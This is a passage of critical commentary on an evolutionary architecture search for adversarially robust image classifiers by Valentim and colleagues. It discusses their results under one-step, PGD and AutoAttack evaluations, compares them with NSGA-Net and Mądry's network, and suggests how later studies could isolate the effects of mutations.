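The score rewarded resistance to a one-step attack, and evolution produced a network that has it. PGD still broke the network almost completely, so the extra resistance may come from gradients that are less useful for a single step rather than from a larger distance to the decision boundary. After adversarial training, the evolved network classified 34.0% of all test images correctly under ℓ∞ AutoAttack, compared with about 40% for NSGA-Net and 44.04% for the 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues. Valentim and colleagues suggest that the evolved network, which has eight times as many parameters as NSGA-Net, needed different training settings. This is plausible given how much the right settings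 varied between architectures in the other studies, but it means the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the architecture.

The result also gives little evidence about causes. The winner differs from NSGA-Net in its layers, connections, activations and size, and it has four extra fully connected layers before the output. Any of these differences could explain its ten-point lead against ℓ2 attacks. That lead is the most surprising result because the search never used ℓ2 attacks. None of the explanations predicts that one architecture should be better against ℓ2 attacks and worse against ℓ∞ attacks after the same adversarial training.

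A search like this could tell us more if researchers studied the whole population. The five runs evaluated 2,000 networks, most of which differ from a parent by a few mutations. Comparing parents with offspring for each kind of mutation would come close to a controlled experiment on the component it changes. Valentim and colleagues chose the one-step attack because a stronger one would reduce almost every network's accuracy to zero, leaving evolution no differences to select on. PGD with a smaller budget, such as 1/255, could also preserve those differences and would make the comparisons more informative. They also found that small mutations changed accuracy under attack less predictably than clean accuracy, so researchers would have to train each pair several times to separate the effect of a mutation from chance.
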